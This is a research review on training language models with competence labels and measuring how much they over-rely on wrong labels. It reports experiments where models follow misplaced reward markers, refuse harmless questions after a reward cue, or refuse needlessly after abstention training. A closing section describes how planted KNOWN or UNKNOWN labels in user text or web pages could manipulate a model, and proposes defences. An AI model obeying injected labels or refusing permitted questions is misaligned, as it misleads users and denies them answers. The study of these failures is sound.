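Neural networks often learn a simple rule rather than a complicated one that fits the training data equally well. Jia and Wu suggest this simplicity bias as one reason their models followed the markers. If it also applies to competence labels, "answer if the label reads KNOWN" should be easier to learn than judging whether the model knows which city was European City of Culture in 1990. Jia and Wu did not measure how complex either rule was, so this remains a conjecture for language models with labels.

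The evidence for the general tendency comes mostly from small networks and images. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), a network was trained on data where one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the right class perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained network to guessing, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found a consistent order of preference among equally valid cues, such as colour over orientation.

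Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will move on to the harder rule. They treat learning as compression, in which the total cost of a rule is

cost of describing the rule + N × extra cost per example

with N the number of training examples. A complicated rule is worth its higher fixed cost only once it has saved enough on the examples. Suppose that judging one's own knowledge takes 10,000 more bits to describe than following the label, and that it predicts the targets perfectly (both assumptions are for illustration). If the labels are 90% reliable, following them costs 0.47 bits per example, and the harder rule pays off after about 21,000 examples. At 99% reliability it takes about 124,000 examples, and with perfect labels the harder rule never pays off.

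Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the easy cue and shape the harder one. Noisier colours made the networks switch to shape sooner. Across all their settings, including some with a third, more complicated cue, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

These networks started from random weights, whereas a language model has already learned a lot before fine-tuning. Marty and colleagues suggest that this pretraining makes complicated rules easier to learn. If models already have an internal confidence signal that they use to decide when to abstain, as Kumaran and colleagues found, the harder rule may also be easy to learn. The preference for simple cues also depends on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input steered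 networks towards either of two cues.

Simplicity bias may not be needed to explain why models follow near-perfect labels, since following them is also the best way to lower the loss on questions the model can't answer by itself. Part of the tendency may also exist before any training on labels. Jia and Wu fine-tuned one model on general instructions without any markers, and it still chose the wrongly marked option in 59.7% of cases. An experiment could separate these explanations by making the label harder to read while keeping its reliability fixed, for instance by spreading it over several code words. If models follow labels because labels are simple, the model should then rely on the label less, at least early in training.

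## What does a trained model do when the label is wrong?

Models trained only on correct labels tend to follow wrong ones, even on questions they could have answered without one. The strongest evidence comes from Jia and Wu, who marked the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Their marker indicates the answer, not what the model knows, so applying the result to competence labels is an inference.

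### Moving a marker to a wrong option

Jia and Wu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. In training, "(Reward: 5)" followed the correct option, "(Reward: 0)" followed the other four, and the target was the correct letter. They then ran a label-swap test, moving the high reward to a random wrong option and changing nothing else. They repeated the experiment with other words in the marker, including the made-up word "Florp". The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the wrongly marked option.

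| Word in the marker | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Score | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Temperature | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Florp | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reward, but no markers in training | 16.4 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

The nonsense word had as strong an effect as "Reward", so the models must have learned what the marker meant from the training examples. A marker without a number also worked. In a separate run, a short description followed the correct option during training. When such a description then followed a wrong option, Qwen3-8B chose that option in 99.8% of cases.

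A model that ignored the marker and got 80% of the questions right would pick any particular wrong option about 5% of the time. The 12–16% in the bottom row therefore suggests that the marker slightly influenced even models that had never trained with it. In other runs this figure ranged from about 9% to 32%.

Jia and Wu also put the high reward on a random option, so its placement gave no information about which answer was correct. The trained models still chose that option on 99–100% of questions, and their accuracy fell to 22–26%. Models trained without markers scored 73–84% on the same questions.

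### How reliable the marker was in training

In the main experiment, the marker was always on the correct option. To test how much this mattered, Jia and Wu varied p, the probability that the marker was on the correct option during training. Otherwise, it was on a random wrong option, but the training target was still the correct letter. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-8B followed a misplaced marker in 5.3% of cases after training with p = 0.5 and in 94.6% after training with p = 1.

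Between these extremes, the rate at which models followed the label rose steeply with p. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems that the researchers turned into multiple-choice questions, the rate was halfway through its rise when p was between about 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the model and the fit.

This is close to the point where following the marker becomes more accurate than ignoring it. Suppose a model can answer 85% of the problems correctly by itself, the marker is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model is right and the marker wrong with probability 0.85(1 − p), and the marker is right and the model wrong with probability 0.15p, so following the marker is better when p exceeds 0.85. Models trained with p = 0.5 scored 81–87% on GSM8K without the marker, so the switch came at about that point or a little later. The models' behaviour therefore suited the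 reliability they had seen in training, but it becomes harmful when labels in use are less reliable, as predicted labels usually are.

### Taking the marker away

On CommonsenseQA, a developer could not have detected such dependence by testing the model without labels. Without markers, the trained models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly on average, at most about eight points below models that had never seen a marker. But when the marker was on a wrong option, the same models followed it instead of using their ability to do the task, and scored close to zero.

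On GSM8K, accuracy without the marker was only 32–41% after training with perfect markers, compared with 67–81% after training with p = 0.9 and 81–87% with p = 0.5. Jia and Wu offer no explanation, because the two experiments also differed in their prompts and training settings. The models may not have lost an ability they had. Before fine-tuning, they scored only 9–16% on this test, partly because more than half of their outputs contained no readable answer. Training with perfect markers may instead have failed to teach them to solve the problems in the required format, since copying the marked letter was enough.

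With competence labels, this problem would appear when the predictor fails and the model receives a question without a label. The model might still judge for itself when to abstain, or it might never have learned to. The marker results show that both are possible and that developers need to test missing labels and wrong labels separately.

### Fewer markers, other training and instructions

A small number of marked examples was enough to create some dependence on the markers. When Jia and Wu included 61 marked questions in a training set of 6,000, Gemma's accuracy under a misplaced marker was 47.8%, compared with 81.5% for a model trained only on unmarked questions. For Qwen3, the figures were 49.6% and 66.8%. When a tenth of the questions had markers, accuracy under a misplaced marker was 8.0% for Gemma and 10.4% for Qwen3, although both still scored above 80% with no marker. These were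 single training runs, and the models trained without markers took a larger test, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Training on unmarked questions seems to have helped, since models trained only on them followed misplaced markers far less often than the model trained on general instructions (59.7%). Jia and Wu suggest that this training suppresses an existing tendency to follow markers, and that training with markers may partly remove the suppression rather than create the tendency.

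Preference training also produced dependence on the label, at least in Qwen3. The researchers used direct preference optimization, with the correct letter as the preferred answer and a random wrong letter as the rejected one. Higher values of a setting called β keep the model closer to its original behaviour. The wrongly marked letter scored highest in 80.9% of cases at β = 0.05 and 61.9% at β = 0.1, compared with 99.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. At β = 0.5 the measure didn't work, because option A always scored highest. These figures are based on scores for the next token, not finished answers. The models had begun to reason aloud, and the test cut them off before they answered.

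Telling the models in the prompt to ignore the marker barely helped. Qwen3 still followed the misplaced marker on 97.0% of questions and Gemma on 100.0%. For Qwen3, the instruction corrected five of 300 answers. Jia and Wu tried only one wording in this test, so another might work better. They also put an instruction to ignore the marker into every training example, and the models still followed it more than 99% of the time. But the marker was always right in that training, so training didn't reward the models for ignoring it.

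Asking Gemma to reason step by step first also had little effect, as it still followed the marker in 89–93% of cases. A competing annotation worked better: when "(Correct answer)" was on the right option and the high reward was on a wrong one, Qwen3 followed the reward in only 13.8% of cases, and Llama chose the option tagged as correct in 96.9%. The models could still use other information in the prompt, but these results show only that one tag can override another, not that the models would rely on their own knowledge rather than a tag.

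### From markers to refusals

KNOWN and UNKNOWN labels affect training differently because neither names an answer. If every question labelled UNKNOWN has the target "I don't know", the label alone determines the reply, just as the marker determined the letter. With KNOWN, the model still has to find the answer. The models in Jia and Wu's experiments followed the marker almost every time, but that result is a better guide to false UNKNOWN labels than to false KNOWN ones. A quiz assistant trained on measured labels might refuse almost every question labelled UNKNOWN, including those it could easily answer.

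One of Jia and Wu's smaller experiments produced such refusals. They trained the three models on general instructions, with a line in the system prompt promising "5 reward" for a response that appropriately completed the request. They then changed the line to promise the reward for politely declining to answer, and asked harmless questions, such as what colour the sky is on a clear day. All three models refused every question, while models trained without the reward line refused none. With "florps" in place of "reward", Llama refused 79.3% of the questions and the other two still refused all of them. However, the line specified refusing as the response to give, so it was much closer to an instruction than the word UNKNOWN would be.

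### Mistakes made by a real predictor

Jia and Wu misplaced their markers on purpose, but the linguistics paper *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (Shimoji, 2026) shows what happens when the wrong labels come from an actual predictor. Shimoji worked on Irabu, an endangered language of southern Japan. To analyse recorded speech, linguists split each word into meaningful parts (morphemes) and give each part a gloss, a short note on its meaning or grammatical function. Shimoji trained a small neural network, much simpler than a language model, to predict the grammatical glosses from about 47 minutes of annotated speech.

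One version of the network also received each morpheme's part of speech, such as noun or case particle, which can help determine the gloss. The particle *ga*, for example, has six possible glosses, and the part of speech is enough to identify three of them. A human expert supplied the tags in training, but in automatic use they came from a separate tagger that was right 88% of the time. The expert's tags correspond to measured labels and the tagger's to predicted ones. The table shows the percentage of correct glosses on the test data, averaged over five training runs.

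| Morphemes | Expert's tag | Tagger's tag | Network without tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 371 that the tagger got right | 96.3 | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| 34 that the tagger got wrong | 65.3 | 21.8 | 49.4 |
| All 405 | 93.7 | 89.7 | 89.3 |

Where the tagger was wrong, the network did less than half as well as the version that received no tags. This is over-reliance in the strict sense. Shimoji attributes it to the training data, which contained no wrong tags. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison didn't include a network trained on the tagger's own output, which would have tested it.

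A wrong tag cost 27.6 percentage points and a correct one gained only 3.0, so each mistake did about nine times as much harm as a correct tag did good. If q is the share of correct tags, the tags raise accuracy only when

3.0q > 27.6(1 − q)

or when q is above about 0.90. The tagger was right on 91.6% of these morphemes, so almost nothing remained of the benefit that perfect tags would have brought.

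Shimoji also added random mistakes to the expert's tags and found that the network could tolerate an error rate of about 14%. At the same error rate, the real tagger's mistakes did more damage because they fell on difficult morphemes. Competence labels are likewise least reliable for questions the model half knows, so a test that flips labels at random could underestimate the harm from a real predictor with the same average error rate.

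The tags described words, not the network's abilities, and the result rests on only 34 wrongly tagged morphemes.

### Forcing a confident tone

Mielke and colleagues ran the closest direct test on a system built around a model's own knowledge six years ago. They used a predictor to choose a control token that made BlenderBot admit ignorance, express doubt or sound sure. They also bypassed the predictor and used the same token for every question.

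When every question carried the token for sounding sure, 96.5% of the replies sounded confident, and only 7.9% of those were right. About 89% of all questions therefore got a confident wrong answer, compared with roughly 24% for the original chatbot and about 1% for the version with the predictor. Only 0.7% of replies sounded confident when every question carried the token for doubt, and 0.8% did with the token for admitting ignorance.

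The chatbot thus followed the "sure" token almost everywhere, although it was wrong more than nine times out of ten. In one randomly selected example, the question was how many von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*. The original chatbot wrote that it wasn't sure and added a false fact about the film's origin. With the "sure" token it stated that there were eight, including Johnny Depp. (There are seven.)

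Forcing the "sure" token had one benefit, which was that overall accuracy rose from 4.8% to 7.7%. This is probably because the model had admitted ignorance in nearly a third of its original replies. To reply confidently it had to give an answer, and the answer was occasionally right. A false KNOWN label might similarly make a cautious model guess, and some guesses would be correct.

This chatbot could answer only about one question in twenty, so expressing doubt was nearly always justified, and wrongly sounding sure was a far bigger problem than wrongly sounding unsure. But the chatbot had learned to treat the token as an instruction about tone. The fact that it followed the token whether or not it was right doesn't show that a model trained to treat the token as evidence would do so to the same degree.

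### Swapping statements of confidence

Nobody seems to have trained a model on competence labels and then swapped the labels while keeping the questions fixed. Recent studies have made this swap, but with models that had no such training.

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, let models reason about a question and then choose between answering and calling a search tool. At the end of the reasoning, the researchers inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" and let the model continue. Everything before that sentence was identical in both versions. They tested nine open models on two question sets, each with about 1,000 questions that require combining several facts.

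Models called the tool more often after the sentence expressing doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. The researchers counted a changed decision as good if the model switched to the tool on a question it couldn't answer alone, or switched to answering alone on a question it could. A median of 42% of changes were good, just two points more than if the changes had been random.

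Each sentence was true for some questions and false for others, so a model that weighed it against its own evidence should have resisted it more often when it was false. These models resisted false sentences hardly more often than true ones, so training on labels would have to teach them to resist the false ones.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) measured the damage from both kinds of wrong label. Four open models solved mathematical problems step by step and wrote two percentages after each step, one for their confidence in that step and one for their confidence in the solution so far. The percentages were almost useless as warnings, since the models gave an average of at least 95% even at the first wrong step. Theron replaced both percentages with 10% or 95%, after either a wrong step or a correct one, and let the model finish.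 In the version below, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work if its rating of the solution so far was under 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 38.0 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 | 32.5 | 76.2 | 53.4 | 58.9 |
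| Mistral-7B | 6.9 | 9.4 | 69.3 | 58.3 | 81.4 |
| Phi-4 | 3.5 | 38.5 | 90.3 | 81.2 | 20.5 |

A rating of 95% after a wrong step corresponds to a false KNOWN, and a rating of 10% after a correct step corresponds to a false UNKNOWN. Llama's score fell by 22.8 points when correct steps were rated 10%. It wrote words of reconsideration such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92% of its continuations after correct steps, nearly the same share as after wrong ones, so it reacted to the rating rather than the quality of the step.

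The last column gives the share of low ratings that must fall on wrong steps for the ratings to do more good than harm. It varied from about 20% for Phi-4 to 81% for Mistral, which rarely fixed a mistake even when warned. Phi-4's figure is the least certain, because its loss after correct steps came from only 17 problems and wasn't statistically significant. The same predictor could therefore help one model and harm another, so developers would have to measure both the benefit and the harm for each model they use.

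Both studies inserted the statement into the model's own text. The experiments on inserted arithmetic errors showed that models accept false claims far more readily in their own reasoning than from an outside source. A label that the prompt attributes to a separate predictor might therefore have less influence than these results suggest.

### Which wrong label costs more

Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence signal, which allows a rough comparison. When they weakened the signal, the model abstained on 66.5% of four-option factual questions and got 59.2% of the rest right. When they strengthened it, the model abstained on only 7.0% and got 53.7% of the rest right. Per 100 questions, that is about 20 right and 14 wrong answers with the weakened signal, and about 50 right and 43 wrong with the strengthened one.

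The extra answers were therefore right about half the time. Under the scoring rule from the first section, where a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, false confidence and false doubt scored equally well at a τ close to 0.5. The model scored better with too little confidence when τ was higher, and with too much when τ was lower.

Whether false KNOWN or false UNKNOWN labels do more harm depends on how much the model knows. Suppose an assistant follows every label, and the predictor is right 90% of the time both on questions the assistant can answer and on those it can't. If the assistant can answer 300 out of 1,000 questions, it receives 70 false KNOWN labels and 30 false UNKNOWN ones. If it can answer 800, it receives 20 and 80. At τ = 0.5, the weaker assistant loses 35 points to false KNOWN labels and 15 to false UNKNOWN ones, while the stronger assistant loses 10 and 40. With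 equal error rates, the two losses are equal when τ equals the share of questions the assistant can answer. BlenderBot's developers therefore had good reason to worry mainly about false confidence, but a strong current model may lose more points to needless refusals, unless mistakes are penalized very heavily.

A developer also has to check whether the labels are better than no labels. If the model would otherwise answer everything, following a correct UNKNOWN label raises the score by τ and following a false one lowers it by 1 − τ. Following the UNKNOWN labels therefore raises the score overall only if more than a fraction 1 − τ of them are right, which is half at τ = 0.5 and a quarter at τ = 0.75. If the labels came from Gemini 3 Flash's own statements about what it knew, only 23% of the UNKNOWN labels would be right, and following them would lower the score unless τ were above 0.77.

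## How can over-reliance be measured and reduced?

A developer can measure how much a conditioned model depends on its labels by asking it each question with the right label, with the wrong label, and with no label. The developer needs the answers without a label to distinguish mistakes the label caused from mistakes the model would have made anyway.

A model handles a question well if it answers correctly, or if it abstains on a question it would have got wrong. (To judge an abstention, the developer has to make the model answer in an extra run.) The label-swap test then gives two rates:

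over-reliance rate = (questions handled well without a label but badly with the wrong one) / (questions handled well without a label)

under-reliance rate = (questions handled badly without a label and still badly with the right one) / (questions handled badly without a label)

Suppose three quiz assistants take the same 100 questions. Without labels, each answers all of them and gets 60 right.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
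|---|---|---|---|
| Handled well, no labels | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Handled well, all labels right | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| Handled well, all labels wrong | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60/60 = 100% | 0/60 = 0% | 48/60 = 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0/40 = 0% | 20/40 = 50% | 24/40 = 60% |
| Handled well, 75% of labels right | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| Handled well, 50% of labels right | 50 | 70 | 44 |

With a predictor that is right 75% of the time, assistants A and B have the same overall accuracy, although A follows every label and B never gives up a right answer. Their accuracy differs only when the predictor gets worse. Assistant C gains 12 questions from right labels and loses 12 to wrong ones, so it handles 60 well, as many as it did without labels. A developer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that C ignores the labels.

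The last two rows assume that the predictor's mistakes are spread evenly across all questions. Real mistakes tend to fall on difficult cases, as Shimoji found with part-of-speech tags, so the developer should also calculate both rates on the predictor's own output. That leaves fewer questions to count. At 75% reliability, for instance, only 15 of the 60 questions that the assistants handle well have a wrong label.

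Models that sample their answers sometimes change them by chance. On a second try, the chemistry model got wrong a quarter of the questions it had first answered correctly. The developer therefore needs a second run without labels to measure how often this happens. The comparison should also include a model trained without labels, because the over-reliance rate won't show whether training on labels has weakened a model's own judgement. A weakened model has fewer right answers that a wrong label could change.

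### Measures from research on people

These rates come from research on how people take advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces them to the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides how to use it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues had people make a decision before and after seeing an AI's advice. They counted only the cases where the advice differed from the first decision, because when the two agree, we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Their "relative self-reliance" is the share of correct first decisions that people keep when the advice is wrong, and "relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong first decisions that they correct when the advice is right. The over-reliance rate above is one minus relative self-reliance, and the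 under-reliance rate is one minus relative AI reliance.

Studies define the terms differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used these measures, and another ten used an older definition, which counts anyone who ends up wrong after wrong advice as having over-relied. By that definition, Assistant B would have an over-reliance rate of 40%, although no wrong label ever made its behaviour worse.

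A single combined score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain must have come from accepting good advice more often.

### Training on realistic labels

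The evidence for the following remedies comes from related systems and other kinds of label. Nobody seems to have tried any of them on a model trained with competence labels and then measured both rates.

The most direct remedy is to train the model on predicted labels instead of measured ones. UAlign did this, but its predictors labelled the same questions they had learned from, which probably made the labels too accurate. To avoid this, developers can split the training questions into five parts, train a predictor on four, label the fifth, and repeat until every question has a label. The target replies must still come from checking the model's answers, because targets based on the predicted labels would teach the model to follow the labels even when they are wrong. For example, if the predictor labels the City of Culture question KNOWN but the model gets it right only twice in ten tries,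 the target remains "I don't know", which teaches the model that a KNOWN label can be wrong.

This means training five predictors instead of one, which takes little extra compute for a probe that needs a few hundred questions but much more for a fine-tuned language model. Neither UAlign nor Shimoji's experiment tested whether doing this reduces over-reliance.

If no predictor exists yet, developers can deliberately make some of the measured labels wrong. They should set a separate error rate for each group, for example by changing 10% of the labels on questions the model can answer and 30% on those it can't. Jia and Wu's reliability experiment is good evidence that making some labels wrong reduces obedience, though only for answer markers.

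A model trained on labels with random errors learns to discount all labels equally. If the labels come from a real predictor, the model can also learn where that predictor tends to fail, so predicted labels are the better choice where they are available. Too many errors in training also make a model under-rely on good labels. Instead of fixing a single error rate, developers could vary it in training and state it in the prompt ("labels like this are right 80% of the time"). This is untested for a stated reliability, but He and colleagues used the same method to teach a model to respond to a stated threshold.

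### Leaving the label out of some examples

If some training examples have no label, the model has to learn what to do without one. Developers who train models on document metadata often finish with a cooldown phase without metadata for the same reason. Leaving out some labels does little harm, since developers only need enough labelled examples to teach the model to use the label.

This remedy protects against missing labels, but probably not against wrong ones. A model can learn to follow the label when there is one and use its own judgement otherwise, and training on unlabelled examples doesn't penalise that. Jia and Wu's models did this with answer markers when only a tenth of their training questions had them. Training therefore has to include some wrong labels as well as missing ones.

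### Giving a probability instead of a yes or no

With a threshold of 0.5, a question with a 55% chance of a right answer and one with a 99% chance both receive the label KNOWN. The number itself would allow the model to rely on the label more in the clearer case. To measure reliance on a number, researchers who study people use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

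If a model's estimate moves from 30% to 60% after it receives a label of 80%, the label's weight is 30/50, or 0.6. The ideal weight depends on how good the label is.

Untrained models make little use of such numbers, at least when they come from users. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025) gave models questions with a correct suggestion from a user, a wrong one or none, as in the label-swap test. In some versions, the user also claimed to be about 20% or 80% sure. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when the suggestion was wrong.

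| Task and model | User 80% sure | User 20% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Exam and reasoning questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Exam and reasoning questions, Mixtral 8x22B | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Exam and reasoning questions, Gemma 2 9B | 20.3 | 17.5 |
| Outcomes of conversations, Qwen2 72B | 20.2 | 17.4 |
| Outcomes of conversations, Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 42.5 |

The differences are in the expected direction for most models, but they are far too small. In the second task, the models predicted outcomes such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal. If a user is only 20% sure of a deal, that is a reason to predict no deal, yet wrong suggestions made with so little confidence did almost as much harm as confident ones.

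Fine-tuning would therefore have to teach a model what the numbers mean. The predictor also has to be well calibrated. Measured scores can reveal the answer, as with the 0.2 for Glasgow. A few levels described in words may be a good compromise, since Yeh and colleagues found that an untrained model followed phrases more closely than numbers. *FAITH* (2026) trains an estimator that sorts questions into four knowledge states, and describes uncertainty in words instead of numbers.

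### Weighing outside information against memory

The most ambitious remedy is to teach a model to compare outside information with what it knows. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, using passages of text instead of labels. They paired each question with one passage that supported the correct answer and one that supported a wrong answer. A language model wrote most of the wrong passages, but one set came from real mistakes in Reddit posts. They called the ability to answer correctly with either passage "situated faithfulness", and measured it by averaging the model's accuracy with correct passages and its accuracy with wrong ones.

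One study compared three approaches. In the first, the model simply used the passage. In the second, it wrote out its reasons for trusting the passage or its own memory and then chose between them. In the third, a program chose the model's own answer if the model's confidence in it was above a threshold, and otherwise chose the passage's answer.

Huang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to reason better about the choice. For each training question, they told the model which source was right and had it explain why, then told it the wrong source was right and had it explain why. They then used direct preference optimization to train it to prefer the true explanation. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over six sets of questions.

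| Model and approach | Right passage | Wrong passage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, uses the passage | 91.8 | 10.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasons about both sources | 79.5 | 27.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, program chooses | 74.1 | 43.3 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasons after training | 82.5 | 42.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, uses the passage | 93.3 | 10.1 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, program chooses | 81.4 | 52.5 | 66.9 |
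| GPT-4o mini, reasons about both sources | 87.1 | 51.9 | 69.5 |

Without any passage, Llama-3-8B got 47.4% of the questions right. If the wrong passages never led it to a right answer, its over-reliance rate was about 78% when it simply used the passage and about 11% after training. That is a large improvement, but accuracy with right passages fell by 9.3 points. The average gives both kinds of passage equal weight, as if half of all passages were wrong. With w as the share of wrong passages, training beats simply using the passage only if

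32.1w > 9.3(1 − w)

or if w is above about 0.23. A good search system may do better than that, in which case the training would lower accuracy.

The average fell by 7.5 points when the researchers trained the model to give only the final answer, without written reasoning, and by 5.5 points when they used ordinary fine-tuning on the true explanations alone. Explanations written by GPT-4o worked slightly worse than the model's own, probably because GPT-4o knows different facts. Developers who want a model to reason about competence labels should probably use the model's own explanations.

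The gains on new kinds of questions were modest. On the two sets left out of training, the trained model did 5.9 points better than the untrained model that reasoned about both sources, but only 2.7 and 0.4 points better than the one that simply used the passage.

Later work has not removed the trade-off. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes existing methods as still biased towards either the context or the model's memory. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that each method it compared did well with either correct or incorrect contexts, but not both. It treats the choice between context and memory as a Bayesian decision that requires an estimate of how often contexts are correct in the particular system. Competence labels require a similar estimate of how often the labels are correct, because a model can't learn in training how reliable a future predictor will be.

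Models could over-rely on competence labels more than on passages, because they can check a passage against facts they remember but have little to check the word UNKNOWN against.

### Does better weighing cost useful answers?

Research on refusal suggests that models often rely too much on the documents they are given. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave models ten documents with each question, as a search system would. When none of the documents was relevant, Qwen2.5-7B refused 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory. It refused none of those questions when it was given no documents.

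They tried R-Tuning without any documents, and a second kind of training that used the same rule for the targets but added irrelevant documents to each training question. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the published precision and refusal rates.

| | Ten irrelevant documents: right / wrong / refused | One useful document among ten: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
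| Original model | 10.7 / 53.0 / 36.3 | 86.3 / 13.7 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 8.3 / 20.0 / 71.7 | 79.3 / 13.7 / 7.0 |
| Trained with irrelevant documents | 33.4 / 24.4 / 42.3 | 64.3 / 12.7 / 23.0 |

R-Tuning raised needless refusals from 35.5% to 67.8% when the documents were irrelevant, so a model that learns to abstain under one condition can abstain far too often under another. Training with irrelevant documents worked much better in that setting, tripling the share of right answers and halving the share of wrong ones. But when a useful document was present, the same model gave 22 percentage points fewer right answers and made almost as many mistakes as before. It had learned to refuse whatever it didn't know from memory, even when the document contained the answer.

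The published overall accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 78.7%. This understates the loss because the measure counts a refusal as correct if the model didn't know the answer from memory, even if a document contained it.

The obvious fix is to train on both helpful and unhelpful context. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on irrelevant documents alone and on mixtures of irrelevant and useful ones. It refused no questions when tested with a useful document, but it also refused only 6% when tested with ten irrelevant documents. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs a sufficient and an insufficient context for the same question and uses reinforcement learning to penalise both needless answers and needless refusals. Developers could do the same for competence labels by showing the model each training question once with a right label and once with a wrong one.

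Training a model to abstain can reduce its right answers even when it is given no documents. *ConfQA* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B to say that it was unsure whenever its answer had been wrong, then prompted it to answer only if confident. On CRAG, a mixed set of factual questions, wrong answers fell from 25.7% to 4.4% and right answers from 58.7% to 39.4%. Under the scoring rule from the first section, this is an improvement only if τ is above about 0.48. On the harder questions of SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 35.9% to 2.1% and right answers from 20.0% to 4.9%, which is an improvement if τ is above about 0.31.

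### Leaving the decision to a program

Instead of training a model to use the label, a developer can use a gate, a few lines of code that show or withhold the answer. A gate that followed every label would get the same results as Assistant A, with an over-reliance rate of 100% and an overall accuracy that always equals the predictor's reliability. Training a model only to obey its labels therefore has no advantage over using a gate. A conditioned model is worth training only if it resists some wrong labels, or hedges and asks questions sensibly.

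Huang and colleagues' results suggest that whether the program or the model should decide depends on the model. The program beat the untrained Llama-3-8B's own reasoning by 5.2 points, but GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o did better with their own reasoning, by 2.6 and 3.8 points. Current models reason far better than these, which favours letting the model decide. But the program used only the model's confidence, and a better predictor would improve it too.

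A program is especially useful when it has a better option than refusing, such as sending the question to a larger model. Chuang and colleagues trained a small model to write confidence markers and used them to decide which questions to send. With Llama-3-8B on the MMLU exam questions, sending 39% to the 70-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of having that model answer them all. On three other question sets, it took 40% to 65%. The best-calibrated signal was not always the most useful. On medical questions, the fine-tuned model's token probabilities had a slightly lower calibration error than the markers (0.059 against 0.066), but the system had to send 80% of the questions instead of 40%.

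Search is another fallback. The system in *ConfQA* starts a search while the model is answering. It cancels the search if the model gives an answer, unless the question is about something that changes over time. On CRAG, this system answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 61.1% when it always searched, and the median response time fell from 1.9 to about 1.3 seconds. The model's excessive caution did little harm because "I am unsure" led to a search instead of an empty reply.

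Programs can also use more than one signal. Zhou and colleagues compared a model's uncertainty with and without documents to decide whether it should answer from memory, use the documents or abstain. When the model trained on irrelevant documents was given ten of them, needless refusals fell from 46.2% with a simple threshold to 17.6% with this method, and overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. They did not report the same comparison with a useful document present.

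A program always applies its threshold, and developers can change the threshold quickly and check every decision afterwards. But they lose the model's ability to detect a label that makes no sense, or to answer the part of a question it can get right. Developers can also combine the two, with the program handling the clearest predictions and the model handling the rest.

### Why users should not be able to write the label

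If a model has learned to trust the word KNOWN, anyone who can put that word in the right place can make it more confident. A user could do this to get a definite answer to a question the model should decline, then present the guess as the model's considered view. A web page that the model reads could contain UNKNOWN to make it refuse. Users can also cause either effect by accident, for instance by pasting a text about the labelling system.

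BlenderBot made confident mistakes when given a forced "sure" token, which shows how much could go wrong. Telling the model in the prompt to disregard false labels probably won't be enough, because the same kind of instruction failed with answer markers.

The system should therefore add the label itself, using a reserved token that ordinary text can't produce, and remove any imitations from user messages and retrieved documents. A control channel separate from the text would be even safer. Developers can also add training examples in which a user's message contains a false label and the target reply follows the genuine one. If a user says they think the model knows the answer, the model can consider that as it would any other remark, but it shouldn't trust it as much as a tested predictor.

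## What does training with control tokens and document metadata show?

Researchers have trained models on labels about texts for much longer, and on a far larger scale, than on labels about what a model knows. Text labels describe a document's source, quality or topic, never the model's own knowledge, so we can only infer how the results apply to competence labels.

### Asking for one kind of text

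In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar, McCann and colleagues put a control code, such as the name of a website or forum, at the start of each training document. After training, a user could begin a prompt with one of these codes to get text like the documents that had carried it.

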